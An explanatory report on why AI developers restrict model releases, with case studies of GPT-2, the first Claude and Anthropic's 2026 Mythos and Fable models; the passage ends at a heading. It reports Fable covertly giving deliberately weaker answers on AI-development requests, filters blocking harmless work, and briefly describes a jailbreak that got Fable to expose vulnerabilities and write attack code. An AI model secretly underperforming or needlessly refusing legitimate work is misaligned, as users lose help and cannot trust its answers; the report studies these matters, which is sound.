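# Why some AI developers publish decisions to restrict a model's release and others do not: safety culture, maturity and competitive pressure

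## What a restricted release is, and the explanations offered for it

A company that has trained a new artificial intelligence model normally releases it by opening it to the public through a chat application, selling access to other businesses, or posting the model's files for anyone to download. Occasionally, a company holds back a finished model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the leading American developers, each announced that they would withhold a leading model, delay it, or limit it to users they had vetted. Anthropic did so in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which is good at finding security holes in software. Other developers announced few such restrictions or none.

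Observers offer three explanations for why some developers publish decisions to restrict a model's release and others do not. Developers may differ in safety culture, which is roughly whether their people speak up about danger and are listened to. They may differ in the maturity of their safety practice, meaning their tests, rules and records. Or some may face more competitive pressure than others, and so have more to lose by waiting. It matters which explanation is right, because a developer can copy a rival's procedures more easily than its habits of candour. If pressure is the main cause, neither will last long unless rivals wait too.

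### The forms a restriction can take

A restricted release is a decision to withhold a finished model, delay it, release it only to selected users, or release it with some functions removed. A model that a developer drops because it performs badly does not count as finished.

These forms differ a good deal in what they cost the developer. A developer that withholds a model gives up all the revenue it would have earned. One that delays release loses some months of sales and perhaps a lead over rivals, and a delay with no end date is hard to tell from withholding. Vetted access may cost very little, since the developer can charge the chosen users, who may be the customers it wanted most. A developer can also remove functions, releasing the model to the public without, say, its ability to write working attack code. Nearly every commercial model refuses some requests, so it is hard to say when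 removing functions counts as a restricted release. The clearest cases are those in which the developer keeps the full version for itself or a few chosen users.

Release is also a matter of degree. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a range from publishing only a paper with basic technical information to releasing the model with its training data and code. Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude stay on servers that the company controls, and users reach them through the company's own applications. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) and cannot withdraw access afterwards. Limiting access to vetted users and removing functions both depend on control of the servers, so a developer committed to open weights has few options besides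 withholding the model, delaying it or releasing a weaker one. This may partly explain why such developers do not publish decisions to restrict a release.

A published decision is a restricted release that the developer itself announces and explains. The term does not cover restrictions that leak, that a government orders, or that nobody discloses. The announcement may appear in a blog post or in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

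### Four steps to a published decision

Before a developer can publish a decision to restrict a model's release, the model must have a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and the developer's tests must detect it. The developer must then choose to restrict the model and to say so. If any of these conditions is not met, outsiders may not be able to tell which one, because they see only that the model went on sale or did not appear, with no mention of danger.

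The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of the seven firms it examined reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. Those three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), are also the companies that announced restrictions in 2026. The overlap fits an explanation by maturity, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Firms can run tests without reporting them, and the firms that test most may also be the ones with the most such capabilities to find.

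Even a diligent tester can miss things, because what a model can do depends on how users phrase their requests, which tools they connect to it and what software surrounds it. For that reason, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge methods for anticipating misuse to be immature. A developer is unlikely to have a test for a scenario it never wrote down, and Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

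In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation that finds a risk in testing compares its size with criteria set beforehand and, if the risk is too high, reduces it until it is acceptable. A developer can do this by restricting the release, or by adding safeguards and releasing the model to everybody, so a general launch after a worrying test result does not prove the developer was careless. Some developers have set their criteria in a safety framework, a written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

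Deciding to restrict a model's release is separate from deciding to publish that decision, and outsiders depend almost wholly on the companies to learn about it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. A developer that lets outside assessors see confidential material can substantially influence the timing and scope of their work and whether they publish it. A company could therefore restrict models often without appearing in a list of published decisions.

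A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p₁ be the chance that a model has the dangerous capability, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the chances that the developer detects it, restricts the model and says so, each on condition that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of a published decision is then

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

With an invented figure of 0.7 for each, the product is about 0.24. Now take a second developer that is identical except that its tests are poor, so that p₂ is 0.2. Its product is about 0.07. Someone who counted announcements would think the second developer far less scrupulous than the first, when the two are equally willing to hold back and equally willing to say so. (Real decisions are untidier than the formula. A company can restrict a model on mere suspicion, before any test has shown anything.)

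### Safety culture and safety maturity

The idea of safety culture comes from aviation, oil, nuclear power and other industries where accidents can kill many people at once. The psychologist Reason (1997) made one of the best-known arguments for its importance. Airlines across the world fly much the same aircraft, and their crews, controllers and mechanics train to very similar standards. Yet in 1995 a passenger's chance of being in an accident with at least one death ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million on the best, a factor of 42. Reason accepted that national and company resources explained some of the difference and attributed most of the rest to culture.

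This argument works by elimination, so its strength depends on which other explanations have been ruled out. It applies poorly to AI. Airliners are nearly interchangeable, but AI models differ in capability, which might itself explain a restriction. There are also many airlines and a great many flights, but only a handful of leading AI developers, each making a few large release decisions a year.

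The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they handle unwelcome information. In the pathological type, people hide it and "shoot" the messenger. In the bureaucratic type, they may ignore it, but they tolerate the messenger. In the generative type, they seek it out and train people to bring it. After work in the oil and gas industry, Hudson (1999) extended this into a ladder of five steps in *Safety Culture*. He added a reactive and a proactive step and renamed the bureaucratic one "calculative". The table combines his descriptions with the UK Flight Safety Committee's (UKFSC) short definitions of the lower steps.

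| Step | Attitude to safety | What happens to safety information |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | The organisation cares less about safety than about not getting caught | Nobody asks; the organisation collects what the law requires |
| Reactive | It looks for fixes after accidents | Managers demand figures on failures and deny problems for as long as they can |
| Calculative (bureaucratic) | It has systems for managing hazards and applies them mechanically | Staff produce many graphs and statistics, with little follow-up |
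| Proactive | Managers and staff have begun to believe that safety is worthwhile in itself | Managers go out and look for problems and discuss them with the workforce |
| Generative | Safety is part of all work, and people stay uneasy even when nothing has gone wrong | Workers keep themselves informed and demand what they need to prevent problems |

Hudson uses the term "safety culture" only for organisations that have moved past the calculative stage. He thinks procedures have to be in place first but considers them "necessary but not sufficient". An organisation with the right knowledge and declared values may behave impeccably when times are easy, but when trouble comes, people tend to act on their deepest beliefs.

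Writers do not always distinguish safety culture from safety procedure. CAUL OER Collective's *Moving up the Culture Ladder*, a piece of university teaching material, notes that people often call the ladder's rungs levels of "maturity". A discussion of release decisions needs separate names for the two. Safety culture here means the shared norms that determine whether people in an organisation raise, hear and act on safety concerns when doing so has downsides. Safety maturity means how developed the organisation's safety procedures are: its tests, thresholds, named decision-makers, incident reviews and records.

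Either can exist without the other. The American space agency NASA held formal reviews before every shuttle launch, but they did not stop it from launching the shuttle Challenger in cold weather in January 1986. A rubber seal failed, and the crew of seven died. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people on several teams at NASA and its contractors had known about the seal's weakness. The paper uses the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how the organisation had grown used to a known fault.

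The opposite case is like that of nurses who care about their patients, notice that a hospital process produces errors, and quietly work around it on their own ward. The hospital gives them no usable way to report the problem, so other wards keep making the same mistake. An AI company would be in this position if its engineers worried about a model but nobody had written a test for the danger, set a threshold, or given anyone the authority to stop the launch. Whether the company held back would then depend on which people happened to be involved in the decision.

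Researchers disagree about how far managers can deliberately create a safety culture. In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason considers whether one can be engineered and describes what it would need. People must report errors, and they will do so only if they understand and accept the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, is much more sceptical. She reviewed the literature after references to safety culture had more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and found writers using "culture" in three senses: an attitude that causes behaviour, an organisation that managers engineer, and something that emerges from daily practice with no settled outcome. She defends the last sense and concludes that culture "cannot be instrumentalized" to prevent accidents. She also makes a political objection, that studies of safety culture often measure the attitudes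 of the workers with the least authority, and that talk of a shared culture draws attention away from conflicts of interest and differences of power inside the firm.

Her objection applies to AI developers. A phrase like "Anthropic's safety culture" treats the company as one thing, although its safety researchers, sales staff and investors may want different outcomes from the same launch. Asking who had the power to stop the release and who lost by it is more informative. Explanations based on culture can also be circular. If an observer infers a careful culture from a company's decision to withhold a model, that culture cannot then explain the decision. The explanation needs independent evidence of the culture, such as how the company handled earlier warnings from staff.

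### How competitive pressure enters a release decision

Competitive pressure is the revenue, market position or funding that a developer expects to lose by holding back a model while rivals release theirs. The developer holds back if it gives more weight to the harm it expects its release to add to the world than to this loss. When a rival releases an equally capable model, the expected loss rises because customers can go elsewhere, and the added harm falls because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already get one. So a company may withhold a model while it is ahead and release an equivalent one six months later, even if its values haven't changed.

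Pressure can also affect the tests that come before a release decision. Safety work seems to add cost and delay projects, and Kroll and colleagues describe how incentives shift effort from it to new functions. Sometimes people keep carrying out safety procedures for their own sake, even though the procedures no longer reduce any risk. Their example is the aircraft maker Boeing, which suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 under business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not hear about. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. If something similar happened at an AI developer, the tests might never produce a result that forced it to choose between safety and revenue.

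All AI developers compete, so competitive pressure must be stronger for some than for others if it is to explain why only some restrict a release. That is plausible, since a laboratory inside a profitable parent company has different things to lose than a start-up that must keep raising money. But the difference has to be shown case by case, and the relevant figures are mostly private.

### What each explanation predicts, and three rivals

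If safety culture is the main cause, a developer will hold back even when that is expensive and no written rule requires it, because staff raised the concern and leaders acted on it. If safety maturity is the main cause, restrictions will follow from test results and from thresholds the developer wrote down beforehand, and will be more common at developers with fuller procedures than at others with equally capable models. If competitive pressure is the main cause, developers will restrict a release when they are well ahead or when rivals are waiting too, and will lift the restriction once a rival catches up.

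The explanations overlap in what they predict. A company with thorough tests and a comfortable lead fits two of them at once, and a cautious culture is likely to produce thorough procedures in time. Cases where the explanations predict different things are therefore more useful as evidence than cases that fit all of them. Examples include a costly restriction that no framework required, or a framework that the developer rewrote when it became a constraint.

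Other causes could produce the same pattern even if developers did not differ in culture, maturity or competitive pressure. The simplest is capability, since perhaps only a few developers have models dangerous enough to restrict and the rest have nothing to announce. If so, a developer that catches up should start announcing restrictions too.

Another explanation is government instruction. A government may ask or order a developer to hold a model back, and the developer may describe the restriction as its own choice. Such a restriction is evidence of the government's view of the danger, but little evidence of the developer's.

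A developer may also restrict a release because it is commercially convenient. If it is short of computing capacity, it cannot serve everyone anyway and may prefer to launch at a high price to a few large customers. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public also attracts publicity. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank, assumes that commercial incentives will shape how AI capabilities develop and spread, and there is no reason to exclude decisions to restrict a model. Competitive pressure is also about money, but it makes restriction expensive, whereas commercial convenience makes it cheap or even profitable.

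### Two precedents: GPT-2 and the first Claude

Critics have suspected developers of seeking publicity for as long as developers have restricted releases. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text a user gave it. It published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, saying that people might use it to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations in bulk. Larger versions followed in stages, and the full model came out in November. OpenAI's follow-up report that year, by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, found that readers judged the model's text convincing but found no strong evidence of misuse. That result doesn't settle whether the danger was real, because it would be expected if the danger had been imaginary and also if the slow release had given others time to prepare.

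The decision came from OpenAI's policy team, according to Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, correcting an earlier attribution by the same writer to Dario Amodei. Amodei led the research team that built the model, and Jack Clark, the policy director, made the public case for holding it back. Both later co-founded Anthropic, so some of the same people were behind restricted releases at two companies seven years apart. Advocates of the culture explanation can cite that continuity as a sign of lasting convictions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the large AI companies, sees it as a sales technique. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he describes "the same play for seven years", in which the company frightens people, attracts press attention and eventually releases the model.

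GPT-2 counts against one simple form of the maturity explanation, because OpenAI had no safety framework in 2019 and held the model back on the judgement of a few people. The case also fits poorly with Hudson's ladder, in which procedures come before culture.

Anthropic had a working chatbot, the first Claude, in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not put it on sale. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treated the delay as a costly signal, an action that shows intent because someone without that intent would lose too much by taking it. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. Political scientists developed the idea for states that want rivals to believe a threat or a promise, since words alone often fail to convince them. *Four Costly Signaling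 Mechanisms*, a paper from that field, starts from the difficulty of making private information believable.

CSET lists four ways in which a signal can be costly, and AI developers have used or could use all of them:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. A safety framework does this.
- Sunk costs are paid at the outset, as when a developer builds expensive facilities for testing.
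- Installment costs fall due over time, like the sales a developer forgoes for each month that it keeps a model back.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the developer can earn them back later, for example by investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

*Decoding Intentions* classifies Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an example of installment costs. Anthropic waited until another company had released a similarly capable product and accepted the loss of possible revenue. The paper interprets this as an effort to encourage restraint across the industry rather than to win a larger market share later. It compares the delay with OpenAI's publication of a system card for GPT-4 and describes both as attempts to go beyond public statements.

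The timing of Anthropic's release fits more than one explanation. The competitive account predicts that a company that has been waiting will release once a rival does, and after ChatGPT came out, further delay would have put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage and prevented less. But that account does not readily explain why Anthropic waited in the first place, when launching would have made it the first to market.

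According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race and had lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. He has an interest in this account, and nobody can know how an earlier launch would have gone. The larger difficulty is that a signal shows intent only through the loss the sender expected when choosing it. Hardly anyone in 2022 foresaw how large the chatbot market would become, so Anthropic may have expected to lose fairly little from a delay that turned out to be very expensive.

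## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at breaking into software, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic had also held back the first Claude, a much weaker model, four years earlier, but this time it published its reasons. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

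The public first learned of Mythos in March, when a draft Anthropic blog post leaked through a misconfigured publishing system. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning that models of this kind would soon exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. The leak made it hard for Anthropic to stay silent, so its announcement is weaker evidence of candour than an unprompted one would have been. However, the draft suggests that the company already meant to publish the warning.

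### What the tests found

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of the model on 24 February, after spending 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems. It had not taken this precaution with any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in later testing the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic had not trained it for security work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the skill to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous action.

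Standard hacking tests were no longer informative, because Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles in one of them on every attempt. Anthropic therefore tested the model on real software, in one experiment giving it 50 kinds of crash in the Firefox browser and asking it to develop them into an exploit, a working attack that runs code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, whereas the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test was easier than a real attack because Anthropic had left out the sandbox that normally confines a compromised web page. Almost every success also relied on the same two bugs, but the model still did better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed them.

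Outsiders could check a little of what Anthropic claimed. The company said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The programmer Simon Willison looked up the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) also quotes maintainers of the Linux kernel and the widely used program curl, who had begun to receive large numbers of good AI-written bug reports. These reports may not have come from Mythos, but they make a large jump in AI's skill at finding bugs more believable.

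Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities was harder to test. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, 99 percent of them had not yet been fixed, and Anthropic had not said how many it had validated. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known in April.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

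Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers obtained similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and all of them could use it only for cybersecurity.

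Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants to run the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The company promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed.

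Participants got a model that rarely refused security requests, because defenders often need to write an attack to find out whether it works. Anthropic used classifiers, smaller programs that sort requests by type, to monitor for misuse but not to block anything. It planned to turn on blocking in any similarly capable model it sold to the public, and to test the new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

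### A decision outside the safety framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had rewritten in February, did not require the restriction. The company states this in a footnote to the model's 244-page system card, the first it had published for a model that was not on general sale. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that greatly accelerates research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in all these areas, and it expected the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The card covers hacking in a separate section, and Anthropic says it held the model back "largely" because of its hacking skills.

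It is less clear who made the decision. The card gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on how a model changes the company's risk assessment, but Anthropic writes only "we" when explaining why it withheld the model. It does not say whether researchers pressed for the restriction or whether anyone responsible for sales objected, which is the information an explanation based on culture needs most.

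### From a closed model to a filtered one

Anthropic loosened the restriction within two months. On 2 June, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview expands to 150 orgs* (2026), it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic had wanted to expand sooner, but the number of users was no longer its choice alone. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had turned down a plan to add roughly 70 companies when about 50 organisations had access.

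On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public with safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. When a Fable user asked about a high-risk subject, the system blocked the model's answer and in most cases passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic soon had to suspend both versions under a government order, but later restored them.

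| Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Glasswing participants | $25 / $125 after the credits |
| Fable 5 (June) | The public, with safeguards | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Existing Mythos Preview users | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.2 (latest) | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $8 / $40 |

Users complained that the filters caught harmless work, as some had with earlier models. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, conceded at the launch that some benign requests would be blocked at first. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's early figure that at least 95 percent of sessions ran entirely on Fable. Biologists would see a lower share, because their questions are far more likely than most to set off the filters.

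In September Anthropic released updated versions intended to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals. The complaint about data concerned a new rule that Anthropic would keep all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to watch for misuse, even traffic from business customers whose data it had promised not to store. Anthropic also said the filters would now intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The filters may have become more accurate, or Anthropic may have decided to accept more risk, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

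On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger verification programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply to use Mythos and the commercial models Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has the safeguards on. It also reports that on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6 percent, against 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. This result helps explain the change, because withholding Mythos alone would no longer have kept the skill out of circulation once an ordinary commercial model had overtaken a restricted one. Anthropic now restricts functions and gives the full set to users it has checked.

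### The hidden limits on AI development

Without telling users, Anthropic also had Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers to requests about building the most advanced language models, for instance about the systems that train them. When a question was about hacking, by contrast, the user would learn that another model had answered. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers and developers began to protest hours after the launch about the paragraph in the 319-page system card that described the weaker answers.

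Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an essay by business analyst Ben Thompson, reproduces the passage. Anthropic could rewrite the user's request, alter the model's internal activity as it worked, or make small changes to its parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Anthropic said it worried that Fable would help other developers build powerful systems without safeguards to match.

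Anthropic soon made the limit visible by having Fable pass such requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. The company had described the original policy in its system card, but few customers read a 319-page document, and none could have told from an answer whether the policy applied to them. A company can therefore publish a restriction without the people it affects knowing about it.

### Culture and maturity

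The April decision fits some of what a safety culture explanation predicts. Anthropic held back its strongest product although no written rule required it to. It also made unflattering admissions in the system card, including that it had found oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. A company that only wanted to appear careful would have had reason to leave that out, although such an admission can also make the rest of a document more persuasive.

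The release of Fable 5 is harder to interpret in the same way. It came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and Penn said the company had wanted to make the model generally available safely "as soon as we could". These facts show that commercial reasons to release were strong by June, but not that Anthropic lowered its standards. There is no comparable evidence of how strong those reasons were in April.

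Maturity explains how Anthropic knew what the model could do. Its staff tested the model on real programs after the usual puzzles had become too easy, and many partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement. The decision to withhold it, however, was a judgement that unnamed people made from the testers' findings, not the result of a threshold set in advance. The GPT-2 decision was also a judgement, but the evidence behind it was far weaker.

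There were also lapses in procedure, including the leak in March. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk* mentions reports of unauthorised access to Mythos, which Anthropic investigated. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, argues that the company broke its own policy on timing. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The discussion appeared in the system card on 7 April, when many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for weeks. Whether Anthropic was late depends on whether giving partners access counts as a release, and that uncertainty is awkward because the company's main restriction was to limit access to partners.

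### Scarce computing capacity

Many critics accept that Mythos was dangerous but doubt that danger was the only reason Anthropic withheld it. Some suspect that the company lacked the computing capacity to serve the public. White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's account of a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic had signed new supply deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

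Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* argues that scarce computing capacity may have slowed Anthropic, but that safety concerns were the deciding factor. Anthropic did not mention capacity in its own explanation. In April it said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely, and in June Penn attributed the timing of Fable 5 to greater confidence in those safeguards.

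A shortage of computing capacity would explain a small launch, but not why Anthropic told governments and banks that the model was dangerous. Anthropic could have set usage limits or a high price without that warning, which brought scrutiny that a company merely short of servers would have had reason to avoid. Still, a shortage could have made a cautious decision easier to accept inside the company, though outsiders can't tell how much without Anthropic's private capacity figures.

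### Price and publicity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised the price and the publicity. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and sells bomb shelters for $100 million. He said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

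Altman's jibe gets the direction of payment wrong, since $100 million was the most that Anthropic offered to give participants in credits. The objection still has some force, because a participant that had come to rely on the model would have had to pay two and a half times what Anthropic charged for Fable 5 two months later once the credits ran out. Altman was also a rival with an interest in the argument. In September, OpenAI announced that it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity functions of its own new model, Astra, to trusted testers.

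The DeepLearning.AI article finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in the announcement but allows that the caution may have been justified. Willison also thought that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but this time he expected the danger to be real. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the quality of the evidence. *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes her complaint that Anthropic had used "purposely vague language" and her suspicion that it was seeking investment without scrutiny.

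Anthropic responded to the complaint about evidence by publishing technical details of flaws that had already been repaired, along with hashes for others. Much of its case had to wait because describing unrepaired flaws openly would have helped attackers. In a statement that Willison (2026) posted in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the wider charge that AI companies trade on fear. He argued that the public distrusts AI mainly because it distrusts companies and governments, and that a cheerful marketing campaign would not change that. His argument addresses the claim that warnings gave AI its bad reputation, but not the narrower claim that a warning about Mythos helped to sell it.

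The restriction surely brought Anthropic attention. Any developer that announced a dangerous model would get attention, so the publicity does not show whether the announcement was sincere. Independent evidence about the model's abilities is more useful. It mostly supports Anthropic, though it covers only a small part of what the company claimed.

### Advantage over rivals

Thompson argues that developers have a commercial reason to limit access to their leading models and sell finished products instead. They spend heavily on these models, and once they release one, rivals can copy much of its ability by training cheaper models on its answers. He expects Anthropic to restrict its models further and to give safety as the reason. But he thinks its leaders sincerely believe that they alone take the danger seriously enough, and that this belief keeps leading them to policies that suit the business.

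The hidden limits in Fable 5 are his best evidence, because they hindered Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic defended the limits by arguing that faster progress by less careful developers would be dangerous, and that its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. The second argument is in tension with the first, because a ban on competing models protects Anthropic's sales whether or not the competitor is careful.

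Project Glasswing gives his reading less support. Google, which makes rival models, and Microsoft were both launch partners. Anthropic also invited other AI companies to help set standards and suggested that an independent body might eventually run the work. Willison regretted that OpenAI was not among the partners.

Anthropic's lead over its rivals also made the restriction easier to accept. Mythos Preview beat the leading models from OpenAI and Google on several tests that Anthropic ran, and the DeepLearning.AI article argues that a company in that position has little to lose by waiting. The April restriction fits the explanation by competitive pressure, but the release of Fable 5 in June fits it less well. By Anthropic's account, reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 outscored its competitors' models on every benchmark, so the company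 opened access while it still believed itself ahead. It may have expected rivals to catch up soon, since it had written in April that such capabilities would spread before long.

### What the restriction cost

Anthropic gave no figure for lost revenue in its announcement or its account of the release decision, and its critics gave none either. Fable 5 launched publicly nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Multiplying those nine weeks by a later model's weekly sales would overstate the loss, because some customers kept paying for Opus. The face value of the credits does not measure the loss either, because it reflects the price Anthropic chose, and the cost of running the model for participants is private.

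The size of the loss also depends on whether Anthropic had spare computing capacity, which is disputed. If it did, it turned away customers it could have served, and the restriction was a costly signal of the kind CSET saw in the delay of the first Claude. If its servers were already full, selling Mythos widely would have meant selling less of something else, and it may have lost very little.

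## Releases restricted at the US government's request, June 2026

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview in April. In June it took two newer models offline because the US government had restricted who could use them. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers at the government's request. Because neither company chose the June restrictions, they are not evidence of its caution, and this report uses them as a comparison for the other cases.

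### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order gave officials no new authority to require a licence or other approval before a release.

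The agencies had until 1 August, so the review process was unfinished when the government intervened in June. It used export controls against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI.

### Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for all users.

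Anthropic complied with the directive but openly disagreed with it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. The government's letter had given no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards, but the company had so far received only verbal evidence of it. The technique essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall models over such narrow jailbreaks, new releases would halt across the industry. However, it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

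Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing capacity, found the jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned officials that the safeguards were flawed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The government may have asked Anthropic to restrict Fable voluntarily before ordering it to. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull the model from the market. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the government had first sought voluntary action. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep.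 Liccardo, 2026), they also asked what tests the decision was based on and whether the department had judged other developers' models by the same standard. If Politico's account is right, Anthropic refused to restrict the model until it was legally ordered to.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

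Fable returned slightly more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The government's intervention therefore had a lasting effect on the public version's behavior, and a user blocked by the new filter could easily have attributed it to Anthropic's own caution.

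### Security experts dispute the evidence

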